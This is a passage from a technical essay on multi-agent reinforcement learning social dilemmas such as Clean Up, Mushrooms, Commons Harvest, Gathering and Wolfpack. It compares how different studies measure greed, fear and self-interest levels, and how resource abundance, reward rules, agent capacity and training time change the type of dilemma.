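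This affects how the dilemma could be resolved. In ordinary chicken, a group of defectors is unstable because any one of them would gain by cooperating. In SocialJax's Clean Up, all seven agents can remain defectors because none gains by switching alone. A lone cleaner also loses nothing, so the game has no fear in the strict sense, but several agents still need to start cleaning together, as in a stag hunt. Self-interest is therefore enough to start the cleaning in OpenCleanup but not in SocialJax's Clean Up, even though both are "greed only".

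In Clean Up, Willis and colleagues compare cooperators with defectors who also tend to clean the river but wait until it is dirtier. Reducing the pollution takes at least two agents cleaning at once, so the total return jumps when the number of cooperators rises from one to two. The game meets their definition of a dilemma, so an agent does better by defecting in at least one mix of cooperators and defectors, but they do not say whether the motive is fear or greed. Their diagram shows the choice of how early to clean, rather than whether to clean at all, as in Hughes and colleagues' diagram.

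If one or two cooperators produce no apples in SocialJax's Clean Up, the total stays at zero, so the game fails the stricter definition of Willis and colleagues but meets the conditions of Hughes and colleagues.

### Externality Mushrooms

In this game, five agents eat mushrooms whose color determines which agents get the reward. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, split among the other four, so the eater gets nothing. In the SocialJax version, the eater also has to stand still while digesting, for 10 steps after red, 15 after green and 20 after blue. Red therefore looks like the selfish choice, since it gives the eater the largest reward and the shortest delay.

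Willis and colleagues found that green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and when co-players eat the extra green ones, the first agent receives a share of the reward. These rewards arrive much later, so agents have trouble connecting them to the original choice. Agents that began training alone, with co-players added gradually, learned to eat green, while agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost only red.

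Willis and colleagues used the first kind as cooperators and the second as defectors, although both had learned from individual reward alone. Agents generally earned more as cooperators, so defecting was a mistake rather than a way to exploit others. The total return was highest with one defector. If that defector earned less than it would have by cooperating, the other four must have gained from its switch, whereas defection normally hurts the other players.

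In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues found fear, meaning that an agent prefers to defect when some of its co-players do. Their cooperators were trained on common reward and behaved more altruistically. They ate 19.6 blue mushrooms on average, compared with 4.1 for agents trained on individual reward. An agent that eats blue mushrooms among selfish co-players spends 20 steps on each and gets nothing in return. The two studies may therefore disagree because the first tested enlightened self-interest and SocialJax tested altruism. The rules also differ, since orange mushrooms destroy red ones in the first study's version and reduce every agent's reward by 0.2 in SocialJax.

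Sharing rewards brought no improvement for Willis and colleagues, whose agents already ate green mushrooms, but it raised the return from 232 to 415 for Guo and colleagues in SocialJax. Guo and colleagues do not report introducing co-players gradually, so sharing may have helped their agents discover a strategy that would have increased their individual rewards even without sharing. A higher return under shared reward is therefore weak evidence of a conflict of interest in this game.

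### Other games in which the type was not the expected one

Guo and colleagues also matched each SocialJax game to a classic dilemma on the basis of its rules. Among the five games that they matched to one of the three two-player types, the measured motives clearly agree with the expected type only in Gift Refinement:

| Game | Agents | Expected type | Measured motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Fear |
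| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Mainly greed |
| Mushrooms | 5 | Chicken | Fear |
| Coop Mining | 6 | Stag hunt | Mainly greed |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | Stag hunt | Fear |

In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, while gold pays 8 to each miner but needs two to four of them within three steps. This looks like a stag hunt if defectors mine only iron, but the measured defectors mined plenty of gold too. The cooperators tended to neglect the iron, so a defector among them could collect it on top of its share of the gold, which explains the greed.

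In an Arena encounter, if p is the share of "cooperate" tokens in an agent's inventory and q is the share in its opponent's, the agent receives

1 + 4q − 2p

This follows from the game's payoff table, in which R is 3, S is −1, T is 5 and P is 1. An agent that lowers p gains the same amount whatever q is, so fear and greed are equal within an encounter. The measured imbalance must come from something else, such as how many encounters each kind of agent has, or from chance.

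Coins is the most surprising case because selfish agents did not collect more coins than agents trained on common reward. Taking every coin seems best whatever the other agent does, since the penalty for taking one of the wrong colour falls only on the other agent, as in the Coin Game. Agents trained on individual reward took 101 coins of their own colour and had a return of 39. Each coin of an agent's own colour adds 1 to the pair's return and each coin of the wrong colour subtracts 1, so they must have taken about 62 of the wrong colour, or 163 in total. Agents trained on common reward took 164, almost all of their own colour. If a lone defector also collects no more coins than a cooperator, greed is close to zero, and a small difference in skill could determine its sign.

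The result might not carry over to other versions of the game. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with only one coin on the map at a time. A cooperator that sees a coin of the wrong colour has nothing else to collect, so it would gain a reward by taking the coin and give up nothing. In SocialJax, coins appear independently across the map, and an agent that takes the wrong colour may be giving up time it could spend collecting its own. Kong and colleagues also drew diagrams for a small Clean Up and for gridworld versions of stag hunt and chicken, and conclude that all four games are suitable extensions of the classic ones.

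### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Different definitions cannot explain the disagreement over Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues compare the returns of a defector and a cooperator when the six other agents cooperate. Guo and colleagues make the same comparison and get the opposite result. The curves from Willis and colleagues would also qualify as a prisoner's dilemma under the conditions of Hughes and colleagues.

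The three SocialJax maps provide some evidence about layout, since Guo and colleagues chose the policies the same way for each. Walls changed how many defectors it took to ruin the harvest, but all three maps showed fear without greed, so the type of dilemma stayed the same. This makes the choice of policies a more plausible cause of the disagreement, though it does not rule out other differences in layout, such as patch size.

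The role of chance is harder to judge. Willis and colleagues found that defectors scored higher than cooperators in every mix. Variation between episodes is unlikely to produce that result, but another training run might have produced cooperators that coped better with a defector. SocialJax's 30 episodes leave more room for error where the curves are close. To separate the effect of the policies from that of the map, researchers would have to run both studies' cooperators and defectors on the same map, which neither study does.

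In Clean Up, the rules explain much of the difference at the lower end of the curves because they determine whether one cleaner can make apples grow. In Mushrooms, the numbers of blue mushrooms show that the cooperators behaved differently in a way that could produce fear. But the two versions also have different rules, so the evidence does not show how much the behavior and the rules each contributed.

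### The self-interest level

Two games of the same type can differ greatly in how hard cooperation is to achieve. Willis and colleagues measure this by asking how much of its own reward an agent can keep before it prefers to defect. Each of N agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(N − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

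The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do, so a higher level means a milder dilemma. It lies between 1/N, where all agents have the same interest in the group's total, and 1, where they need no sharing to cooperate.

If an agent loses 10 apples by cooperating and the others gain 30 in total, the agent will prefer to cooperate once it values a co-player's apple more than a third as much as its own. To find s*, one makes this comparison for every mix of cooperators and defectors and takes the result least favourable to cooperation.

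In the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 4s by defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 4(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when s is below 3/4. The same calculation gives a threshold of 2/3 for the standard versions of chicken and stag hunt, so by this measure the prisoner's dilemma is the mildest of the three.

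Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents instead of calculating it from the curves. They started with selfish policies and lowered s in steps, so that agents had to abandon established habits to cooperate. They then chose the largest s at which the group's return was not significantly below the best. These are the average group returns near the threshold, from five training runs:

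| Share kept (s) | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 208 | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 | – |
| Clean Up | – | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 | 4,313 |

The estimated s* is 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up. In a group of seven, a co-player's apple therefore has to count 33% to 40% as much as one's own in Commons Harvest, and 40% to 50% as much in Clean Up. With sharing, one Clean Up agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples and got its reward from its share of what the others picked.

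The difference between the two games depends on the choice of p-value cut-off. In Clean Up, the return at 0.29 was lower than the best with a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues rejected any value of s with a p-value below 0.1. With the common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have had the same estimate. Agents that had first trained alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated level. The estimates therefore depend partly on how agents learn, whereas s* is defined only by payoffs.

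Guo and colleagues ran a similar test in SocialJax with four levels of sharing. They select the smallest ratio of a co-player's reward to one's own that achieves at least 95% of the best return. They leave formal estimates of s* to future work, but the ratio r converts to a share kept of 1/(1 + r(N − 1)):

| Game | Measured motive | Smallest sufficient ratio | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | Mainly greed | 0.25 | 0.44 |
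| Coins | Fear | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Clean Up | Greed | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | Fear | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Mainly greed | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Commons Harvest, both walled maps | Fear | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | Fear | 1 | 0.14 |
| Gift Refinement | Fear | 1 | 0.20 |

The Clean Up result fits the estimate of Willis and colleagues, but the Commons Harvest result does not. On the open map, a ratio of 0.75 missed the 95% cut-off by only about six points of return, so it is uncertain whether full sharing is required. But a looser cut-off would not remove the disagreement. At a ratio of 0.5, where agents keep 0.25 of their reward, SocialJax agents reached only two-thirds of the best return, whereas the agents of Willis and colleagues had reached their best return when they still kept 0.29.

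A low self-interest level can also exaggerate the difficulty of a stag hunt. The definition requires agents to prefer cooperation even when everyone else defects, but in a stag hunt a group that is already cooperating has no reason to stop. In Gift Refinement, for example, a token triples when an agent gives it away, though the giver gets nothing unless others give in return. Guo and colleagues attribute the need for full sharing to strong incentives to free-ride, but in their diagram, an agent that defects while all the others cooperate earns less. Fear of giving without return fits both results better. If that is the reason, agents may need shared rewards to start exchanging gifts but not to continue.

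## How resource abundance and reward rules change the dilemma

Making apples grow back faster, or raising the reward for hunting together, can change both what agents learn to do and what cooperating and defecting policies earn against each other. Only a change in these payoffs can change the type of dilemma. Leibo and colleagues studied learned behavior and payoffs in separate experiments in Gathering and Wolfpack. The idea that scarcity leads to conflict among learning agents comes largely from the experiments on learned behavior.

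### What agents learned under different rules

Experiments in the game Gathering varied how many steps an apple takes to reappear and how many steps a tagged agent stays out of the game. After 40 million training steps, agents fired their tagging beam most where apples were slow to return or tagged agents stayed out long. The differences between environments appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

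Leibo and colleagues call the length of a victim's absence the "conflict-cost". A higher value need not deter fighting, because the victim loses this time while the attacker gains time alone with the apples. DeepMind's summary of the work mentions only the scarcity of apples, but the length of the absence also affected how aggressive the agents became.

In Wolfpack, raising the team reward relative to the lone reward led to more wolves per capture, and so did widening the capture radius. The result for the reward is clearer, because a wider radius also raises the count directly by including wolves farther from the prey.

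### What the payoff analysis found

Leibo and colleagues played policies from the extreme environments against each other at every combination of settings. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced all three types. Some settings produced no dilemma.

The two sets of policies stayed the same throughout, so the different types in Wolfpack must come from the rules, except where a point is so close to an axis that sampling error could have moved it across. This is good evidence that reward rules can change the type of dilemma, but not about which rules produce which type. The plot of results shows the type of each game, but neither the caption nor the text links the games to particular respawn times, absences, bonuses or radii. We therefore can't conclude from the plot that scarcity turns Gathering into a prisoner's dilemma, or that a large bonus turns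 Wolfpack into a stag hunt, although both are plausible.

Wolfpack has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma only at some settings. Leibo and colleagues' main result, however, is that both games have these payoffs, and they argue that a payoff table would therefore treat the two as identical.

Some later studies repeated the first experiment but not the second. Pretorius and colleagues, for instance, trained agents at seven refill rates but estimated payoffs at only one, so their results show how restraint varies with the water supply but not how the dilemma changes.

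### Why scarcity and long absences make tagging pay

Leibo and colleagues explain the payoffs in Gathering by how much time each agent gets alone with the apples. Greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and eat everything. Fear comes from the fact that two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone (P), whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none (S).

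A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two settings interact. Suppose that an agent can pick at most 20 apples per 100 steps, and that tagging a rival takes 10 steps, during which the attacker picks nothing. A peaceful victim eats alone during those 10 steps and then drops out. Two aggressive agents fight for 10 steps without eating, and each wins half of the fights. These are the average returns per 100 steps:

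| Apples per 100 steps | Steps out after a tag | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 30 | 11 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 4 | 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 22 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 | −2 | Chicken |
| 22 | 5 | 11 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | −4.3 | −10 | No dilemma |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | −5 | 2.5 | Stag hunt |

In the first row, two peaceful agents share 22 apples. An attacker gets 15 apples because it spends only a quarter of its time hunting and the rest alone, picking at full speed. When the victim's absences last only 5 steps, the attacker spends two-thirds of its time hunting, and the victim gets more apples than it would beside a peaceful partner.

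In the last row, with 40 apples, two peaceful agents can both pick at full speed, so greed disappears, but fear remains because an agent that keeps getting tagged still loses most of its eating time and can win some back by shooting. Leibo and colleagues' claim that agents have no motive to defect when apples are this plentiful holds for agents that meet only peaceful partners, as agents trained there usually do. But the payoff analysis also pairs policies with defectors trained elsewhere, which may keep shooting because they learned to there. So peaceful behaviour in a rich environment doesn't show that its payoffs contain no dilemma.

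Extreme scarcity can also break the dilemma condition 2R > T + S. If only 20 apples grow per 100 steps, a single agent can pick all of them. Two cooperators then get 10 each, while a defector and its victim get 15 and 5. The total is 20 either way, so 2R equals T + S.

A two-agent Harvest game with measured payoffs fails the same condition by a wider margin. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) estimated payoffs of about 0.3 for R, −0.01 for S, 0.9 for T and 0.06 for P. The ordering T > R > P > S makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, with both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). But a defector and a cooperator together earned about 0.89, compared with 0.6 for two cooperators, so it is not a social dilemma under the conditions of Leibo and colleagues. These figures describe one setting, and Altmann and colleagues note that the type of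 game depends on how many apples there are and how they regrow.

### How the team bonus changes Wolfpack

The effect of the bonus is easier to calculate because it changes only the value of a capture. Without retraining, the wolves move exactly as before, so each payoff rises linearly with the bonus, with a slope equal to the number of joint captures per episode. Two cooperators normally make the most joint captures, so R rises faster than T, and greed falls.

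Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lone capture pays 1 and a joint capture pays r to each wolf. Two cooperators lose time waiting for each other and make 8 captures per episode, 6 of them together. Two defectors make 14, only 1 of them together. A cooperator and a defector make 12, of which 2 are joint, 7 go to the defector alone and 3 to the cooperator alone. When lone captures are split evenly between wolves of the same kind, the payoffs are:

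- R = 6r + 1
- S = 2r + 3
- T = 2r + 7
- P = r + 6.5

Greed is 6 − 4r, which is positive until r reaches 1.5. Fear is 3.5 − r, which is positive until r reaches 3.5. A bonus of r = 1.25 therefore gives a prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of 2 gives a stag hunt, and a bonus of 4 leaves no reason to hunt alone. There is also no dilemma if r is below 1.1, because two lone hunters then earn more than two that wait for each other.

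The mixed pair's captures determine whether the game in between is a stag hunt or chicken. If the pair made 4 joint captures instead of 2, with 6 going to the defector alone and 2 to the cooperator alone, then at a bonus of 2, T would be 14 and S would be 10, while R would still be 13 and P 8.5. Greed would be 1 and fear −1.5, so the game would be chicken. A cooperator that often arrives in time to share a defector's prey risks little by cooperating, but the defector also gains from the shared captures without having to wait.

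Widening the capture radius could have this effect, since it turns some lone captures into joint ones even if the wolves move exactly as before. But it would do so for all pairs, so whether greed and fear rise or fall depends on how far apart the wolves in each pair usually are. This may be how one game produced all three types, but checking would require the number of joint captures in each kind of match.

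Rescaling all rewards, or adding the same amount to every return, does not change the game type. Adding a constant to the reward at every *step* can change it if episodes differ in length. In Gathering, all episodes have the same length, so the constant adds the same amount to every return. In the gridworld stag hunt, foragers finish sooner than hunters, so a per-step penalty would reduce their returns by less.

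Changing the rewards can reduce cooperation without changing the type of dilemma. Altmann and colleagues tested methods in which agents reward or penalise each other, using a prisoner's dilemma in which R is −1, S is −3, T is 0 and P is −2. Agents using one method, Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents, cooperated under these payoffs but failed to when the researchers scaled all the payoffs up or down together. The size of the incentives that agents learned to offer depended on the original scale of the rewards.

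### Payoffs that follow the state of the resource

Respawn times and bonuses stay fixed throughout an episode, but the resource itself may grow or shrink as agents use it. Evolutionary game theorists model this by making the payoffs a function of the resource. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, describe the resource by a number n, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete). They choose one payoff table for each extreme and mix the two in proportion to n. In one of their examples, this gives:

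- R = 3.5 + 0.5n
- S = 1
- T = 2 + 2.5n
- P = 0.75 + 0.5n

Greed is then 2n − 1.5 and fear is 0.5n − 0.25. Fear becomes positive at n = 0.5 and greed at n = 0.75, so the game passes through two changes of type as the resource recovers:

| n | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.63 | 1 | 2.63 | 0.88 | −1 | −0.13 | No dilemma |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.05 | −0.3 | 0.05 | Stag hunt |
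| 0.9 | 3.95 | 1 | 4.25 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The stag hunt also becomes harder as n rises. At n = 0.6, cooperating is better if at least one in seven partners cooperates, but at n = 0.7, at least half must cooperate.

In a second example, T is 2 + 5n and P is 0.05 + 1.95n, while R and S are as before. Greed now appears first, at n = 1/3, and fear follows at about 0.49. The game between these points is chicken instead of a stag hunt.

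This intermediate game determines what happens in the long run. In the model, strategies spread when they earn more, cooperators improve the resource and defectors degrade it. Weitz and colleagues prove that the population cycles if fear appears at a lower n than greed, as in the first example. Cooperators restore the resource, defectors take over and ruin it, and cooperation returns, with the swings approaching the two extremes over time. If greed appears first, as in the second example, the population settles at a mix of cooperators and defectors with an intermediate resource. The swings persist when the intermediate game is a stag hunt because it pushes everyone towards the same choice. Chicken damps them by rewarding the rarer choice.

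If both motives appear at the same n, the cycles neither grow nor shrink. *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (2026) finds that random fluctuations in the resource can turn such cycles into a stable mix without changing the payoff tables for the two extremes. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* adds that when a resource has dynamics of its own, the outcome also depends on how fast the resource changes relative to the strategies. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, that speed does not affect whether the cycles persist.

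### Why abundance can work in opposite directions

In these examples a richer resource creates the dilemma, while in Gathering abundance removes the main reason to fight. The results are compatible because cooperators do different things in each case. In Gathering they refrain from shooting but produce no apples. Weitz and colleagues have in mind cases such as bacteria that release an enzyme that takes energy to make and gives all of them access to nutrients. When nutrients are scarce, a bacterium that produces the enzyme may benefit enough to make up for the energy it uses. When they are plentiful, it does better by living off the others' supply.

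They also assumed the payoffs in their model, choosing tables in which cooperation is the best reply in a depleted environment and defection is the best reply in a replete one, and then worked out the consequences. In Gathering, greed and fear come from simulated matches, so nobody had to assume how scarcity would affect them.

Caruso, Menegazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics*, make a similar assumption. In their model of a shared stock such as fish, people tend to switch to heavy harvesting when the stock is large and to restraint when it is small. Cooperators harvest at a rate e_c below the regeneration rate b, and defectors at a rate e_d above it. If the stock settles much faster than people change strategy, their equations give

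greed = 1 − e_c / b  and  fear = 1 + e_c / b − 2e_d / b

With e_c = 0.5, e_d = 1.5 and b = 1, greed is 0.5 and fear is −1.5, which matches Caruso and colleagues' description of the game as chicken. Raising b to 3 without changing the harvest rates makes greed 0.83 and fear 0.17, both positive, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But with b = 3 the stock would survive even if everyone defected, so the heavy harvesters would no longer be defectors as the model defines them. Greed and fear also come from the rule for switching strategies, not from the catch, and they do not determine whether R is greater than P. The change therefore does not show that faster regrowth makes a fishery a worse dilemma.

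Chen and Perc (2014) found in *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* that abundance can undermine cooperation for another reason. Players in their model receive endowments from a common resource, and all lose what they have if the group's contributions fall short of a target. Cooperation survived only when the resource was preserved without becoming too plentiful. This result concerns which strategies spread, so it is comparable to the firing rates in Gathering rather than the payoff matrices.

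### When defecting damages the resource

A game can be a prisoner's dilemma in every round without being one for policies that play it over many rounds. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018) study two players who meet repeatedly in a rich or a poor state. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit, which is b₁ in the rich state and b₂ in the poor one. Greed and fear both equal c in either state, so the richness of the resource doesn't affect the type of game. However, the players are in the rich state only if both cooperated in the previous round.

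Hilbe and colleagues focus on a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Against a player that always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting. We can treat it as the cooperating policy, treat constant defection as the defecting one, and fill in the same payoff matrix that researchers estimate for trained agents. With c = 1, b₁ = 1.8 and b₂ = 1.2, the long-run averages per round are:

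| Resource | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rich | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Always poor | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Rich only after mutual cooperation | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | Stag hunt |

Two cooperators keep the resource rich and earn 0.8 each. A defector collects a benefit every second round, and each benefit is worth 1.2 instead of 1.8 because the defector has ruined the resource. Greed becomes negative when b₁ − c > b₂/2, or equivalently when 2b₁ − b₂ > 2c. Hilbe and colleagues derive the same condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable, apart from the borderline case of equality.

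A similar loss may explain the negative greed that Guo and colleagues found in Commons Harvest. The comparison is loose because a player using win-stay, lose-shift also stops cooperating with a defector, and a trained harvester may not.

Simulations by Hilbe and colleagues support the importance of this feedback. The researchers tested all eight rules in which the number of cooperators in one round determines the state in the next. Cooperation evolved only under the two rules in which mutual cooperation led to the rich state and mutual defection to the poor one, regardless of where a round with one defector led. In a version with four players and five states, cooperation was most common when any defection immediately led to the worst state. It was least common when benefits were high in all five states and players therefore had the least reason to protect the resource.

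They also tested a time-out, in which defection temporarily prevents both players from earning anything. This could make full cooperation stable. In Gathering, only the victim is timed out, and longer time-outs make agents more aggressive. Predicting the effect of a time-out therefore requires knowing who is timed out as well as for how long.

These effects may also depend on what players know. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that in some games cooperation is possible only if players have precise information about the state of the environment, while in others it is most common when they have none. Grid-world agents see only part of the map, so they may act as if the orchard were full when most of it is bare.

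The dilemma also depends on how much players value later rewards, because the damage from defecting comes after the gain. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, model a group that risks an environmental collapse if too few members cooperate. When the collapse is severe and distant enough, greater concern for the future can turn the game from a tragedy of the commons into a coordination game, and then into one where cooperating is the better choice whatever the others do. In Gathering, by contrast, greater patience makes attacking more worthwhile, because the attacker gives up apples while aiming and gets them back only once the rival is gone.

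## How agent capacity, learning algorithm and training time change the dilemma

The average rewards two fixed policies earn against each other depend on the environment's rules, not on the size of the neural networks or the kind of training that produced the policies. Changing those rules, for example through faster regrowth or a larger hunting bonus, can change the rewards.

An agent's capacity, learning algorithm and training time can make it more likely to learn cooperation or defection, which changes its behaviour but not the payoffs R, S, T and P. These properties can also make cooperators or defectors more skilful, which changes the payoffs and possibly the type of dilemma. Researchers can detect the first effect from firing rates and harvests, but to detect the second, they have to play cooperators against defectors again.

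The simplified version of Gathering, which uses invented numbers, shows how skill could change the type of dilemma. Here, 22 apples grow per 100 steps, an agent can pick at most 20 of them, and a tagged agent stays out for 30 steps. The table varies only how long an attacker needs to tag its rival and how heavily agents discount later apples. It gives each discounted payoff as the constant number of apples per 100 steps that would be worth the same.

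| Steps needed to tag | Discount factor γ | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 11 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 4 | 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | None | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 | −2 | Chicken |
| 30 | None | 11 | 10 | 10 | 5 | −1 | −5 | No dilemma |
| 10 | 0.99 | 11 | 5.8 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 0.9 | 11 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 | −4.2 | −9.8 | No dilemma |

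An agent with poor aim spends longer hunting, during which it eats nothing and leaves all the apples to its target. If a larger network cut the hunting time from 20 steps to 10, the game would change from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, even though the apple supply and the time a hit agent is out of the game stayed the same.

The discount factor is a special case because it can change the payoffs even when the policies stay the same. The formal definition of a sequential social dilemma uses discounted returns, so the same matches produce a different payoff table when the discount factor is lower. At γ = 0.9, the apples an attacker gains later are worth too little to make up for the 10 steps without food.

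### Network size, patience and stored experience

In their third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the agents instead of the environment. They compared two network sizes, different discount factors, and replay buffers of 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps. A replay buffer stores the recent experience from which a deep Q-network learns. As before, they measured defection by how often agents fired in Gathering and how often wolves hunted alone in Wolfpack.

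| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Less |
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | More | More |
| Larger replay buffer | Less | Less |

Larger networks helped agents learn the harder skill in each game. This increased defection in Gathering, where defecting requires aiming, and cooperation in Wolfpack, where cooperating requires coordination.

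Patient agents defected more in Gathering because the benefit of tagging is delayed, although even they did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant. This explanation doesn't carry over to Wolfpack, where patient agents also defected more. One might have expected them to cooperate more there, since waiting for a partner means giving up a quick capture for a larger reward.

A larger buffer gives an agent more experience of how the other agent behaves. In Gathering, this seems to help agents dodge the beam more than it helps them aim. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

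Leibo and colleagues measured only behaviour in these runs and did not estimate new payoff matrices for larger networks, more patient agents or larger buffers. The experiment therefore shows that these settings affect which policies agents learn, but not that they affect the type of dilemma.

The payoffs may well have changed too. Better aim would raise T, as in the simplified example. Better dodging would lower T and raise S, reducing both greed and fear. In Wolfpack, better teamwork between cooperators would raise R and so reduce greed. A larger network might also improve the peaceful agents in Gathering, because they must avoid heading for the same apple to share most efficiently.

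Perolat and colleagues drew payoff curves for agents of different capacity in their commons game. One diagram compares agents that have a single hidden layer of 5 units with agents that have two layers of 32. Another compares discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. A tagged agent is removed for 25 steps, and an apple that many steps away keeps 7% of its value at the lower discount factor and 78% at the higher one. In these diagrams, the two options are the small and large network, or the low and high discount factor, rather than cooperation and defection. They show, for example, whether an agent gets a higher payoff with a large network when a given number of other agents have one, but not whether capacity changes the dilemma. To test that, researchers would need one diagram of cooperators and defectors with small networks and another with large ones.

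### Training time in a commons

Perolat and colleagues provide the best evidence that payoffs can change as agents learn. In their commons game, the chance that an apple regrows at each step is 1% with one or two apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. An agent training alone on a small map learned a sustainable harvesting policy that was close to optimal. When twelve agents trained together on a larger map, they went through three phases.

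1. **Naivety**, until about episode 900. The agents began by moving at random and eating whatever apples they came across. They gradually learned to head for dense patches and to stop firing the beam, which brought them no noticeable benefit. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's harvest was close to the highest it would ever reach.
2. **Tragedy**, from about episode 900 to 1,500. The agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map around halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.
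3. **Maturity**, from about episode 1,500. Agents discovered that when apples were scarce, they could tag a rival and eat the apples it would have taken. They later began tagging when apples were more plentiful too. The harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

The harvest recovered during the fighting because tagged agents were absent, which gave the apples time to grow back. In a separate run without the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. In another, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It took control of a small territory, kept the apples there growing, and earned more than the others, which stripped most of the rest of the map of apples.

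The length of training therefore affects what a researcher would conclude about behaviour, even though the rules stayed the same throughout. Agents from episode 500 would look harmless, those from episode 1,200 greedy but peaceful, and those from episode 3,000 aggressive.

Perolat and colleagues drew payoff curves for taggers and non-taggers after 500 and 3,000 episodes to see how the incentives changed. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of all the other agents. After 3,000 episodes, when there were more than five non-taggers, the same replacement raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the non-taggers. The externality for taggers had changed sign, probably because skilled taggers harm each other more, so each gains when another stops firing.

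If not tagging counts as cooperation, the game after 500 episodes was not a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, a cooperator must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone else defects. Here, a non-tagger's return fell with each co-player that also refrained from tagging, so it earned less among eleven non-taggers than among eleven taggers. At that stage, tagging looked more like a public service, since it took some of the tagger's time and left more apples for everyone still in play.

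After 3,000 episodes, tagging appeared to be the dominant strategy, although this depends on how the diagram counts non-taggers, which is unclear, as noted earlier. If tagging was dominant, the only equilibrium was for all twelve agents to tag, even though the total return was highest when seven of them did not.

The late game is a social dilemma only if twelve non-taggers also earn more than twelve taggers. The peak at seven does not establish this, because the total falls again between seven and twelve. The training history suggests that the condition may fail. Skilled harvesters that hardly tagged earned less than half the original harvest, while those that often tagged earned slightly more than it. The comparison is indirect, since the non-taggers in the late diagram may have learned to harvest differently. But unless they harvested with much more restraint than the agents in the tragedy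 phase, twelve non-taggers would have earned less than twelve taggers.

Training therefore changed the payoffs in this game while the rules stayed the same, but the evidence does not show a change from one classic dilemma to another. It also does not show whether better harvesting or better aim was responsible, because both could have improved between the two diagrams. Researchers could separate the effects of these skills by pairing taggers from episode 3,000 with non-taggers from episode 500, and taggers from episode 500 with non-taggers from episode 3,000.

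### Training schedules that hide a better strategy

The order in which agents meet different situations can matter as much as the length of training. In Externality Mushrooms, agents learned to eat the shared green mushrooms only if they started alone and met their co-players gradually. The reward rule in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* explains why this schedule worked. A green mushroom gives each of n agents 2/n, while a red one gives 1 to the eater alone. An agent on its own gets 2 for green and 1 for red, so green is obviously better. With two agents, both colours give the eater 1. With five, the eater's immediate reward for green is only 0.4, so the long-term advantage of green is harder to discover.

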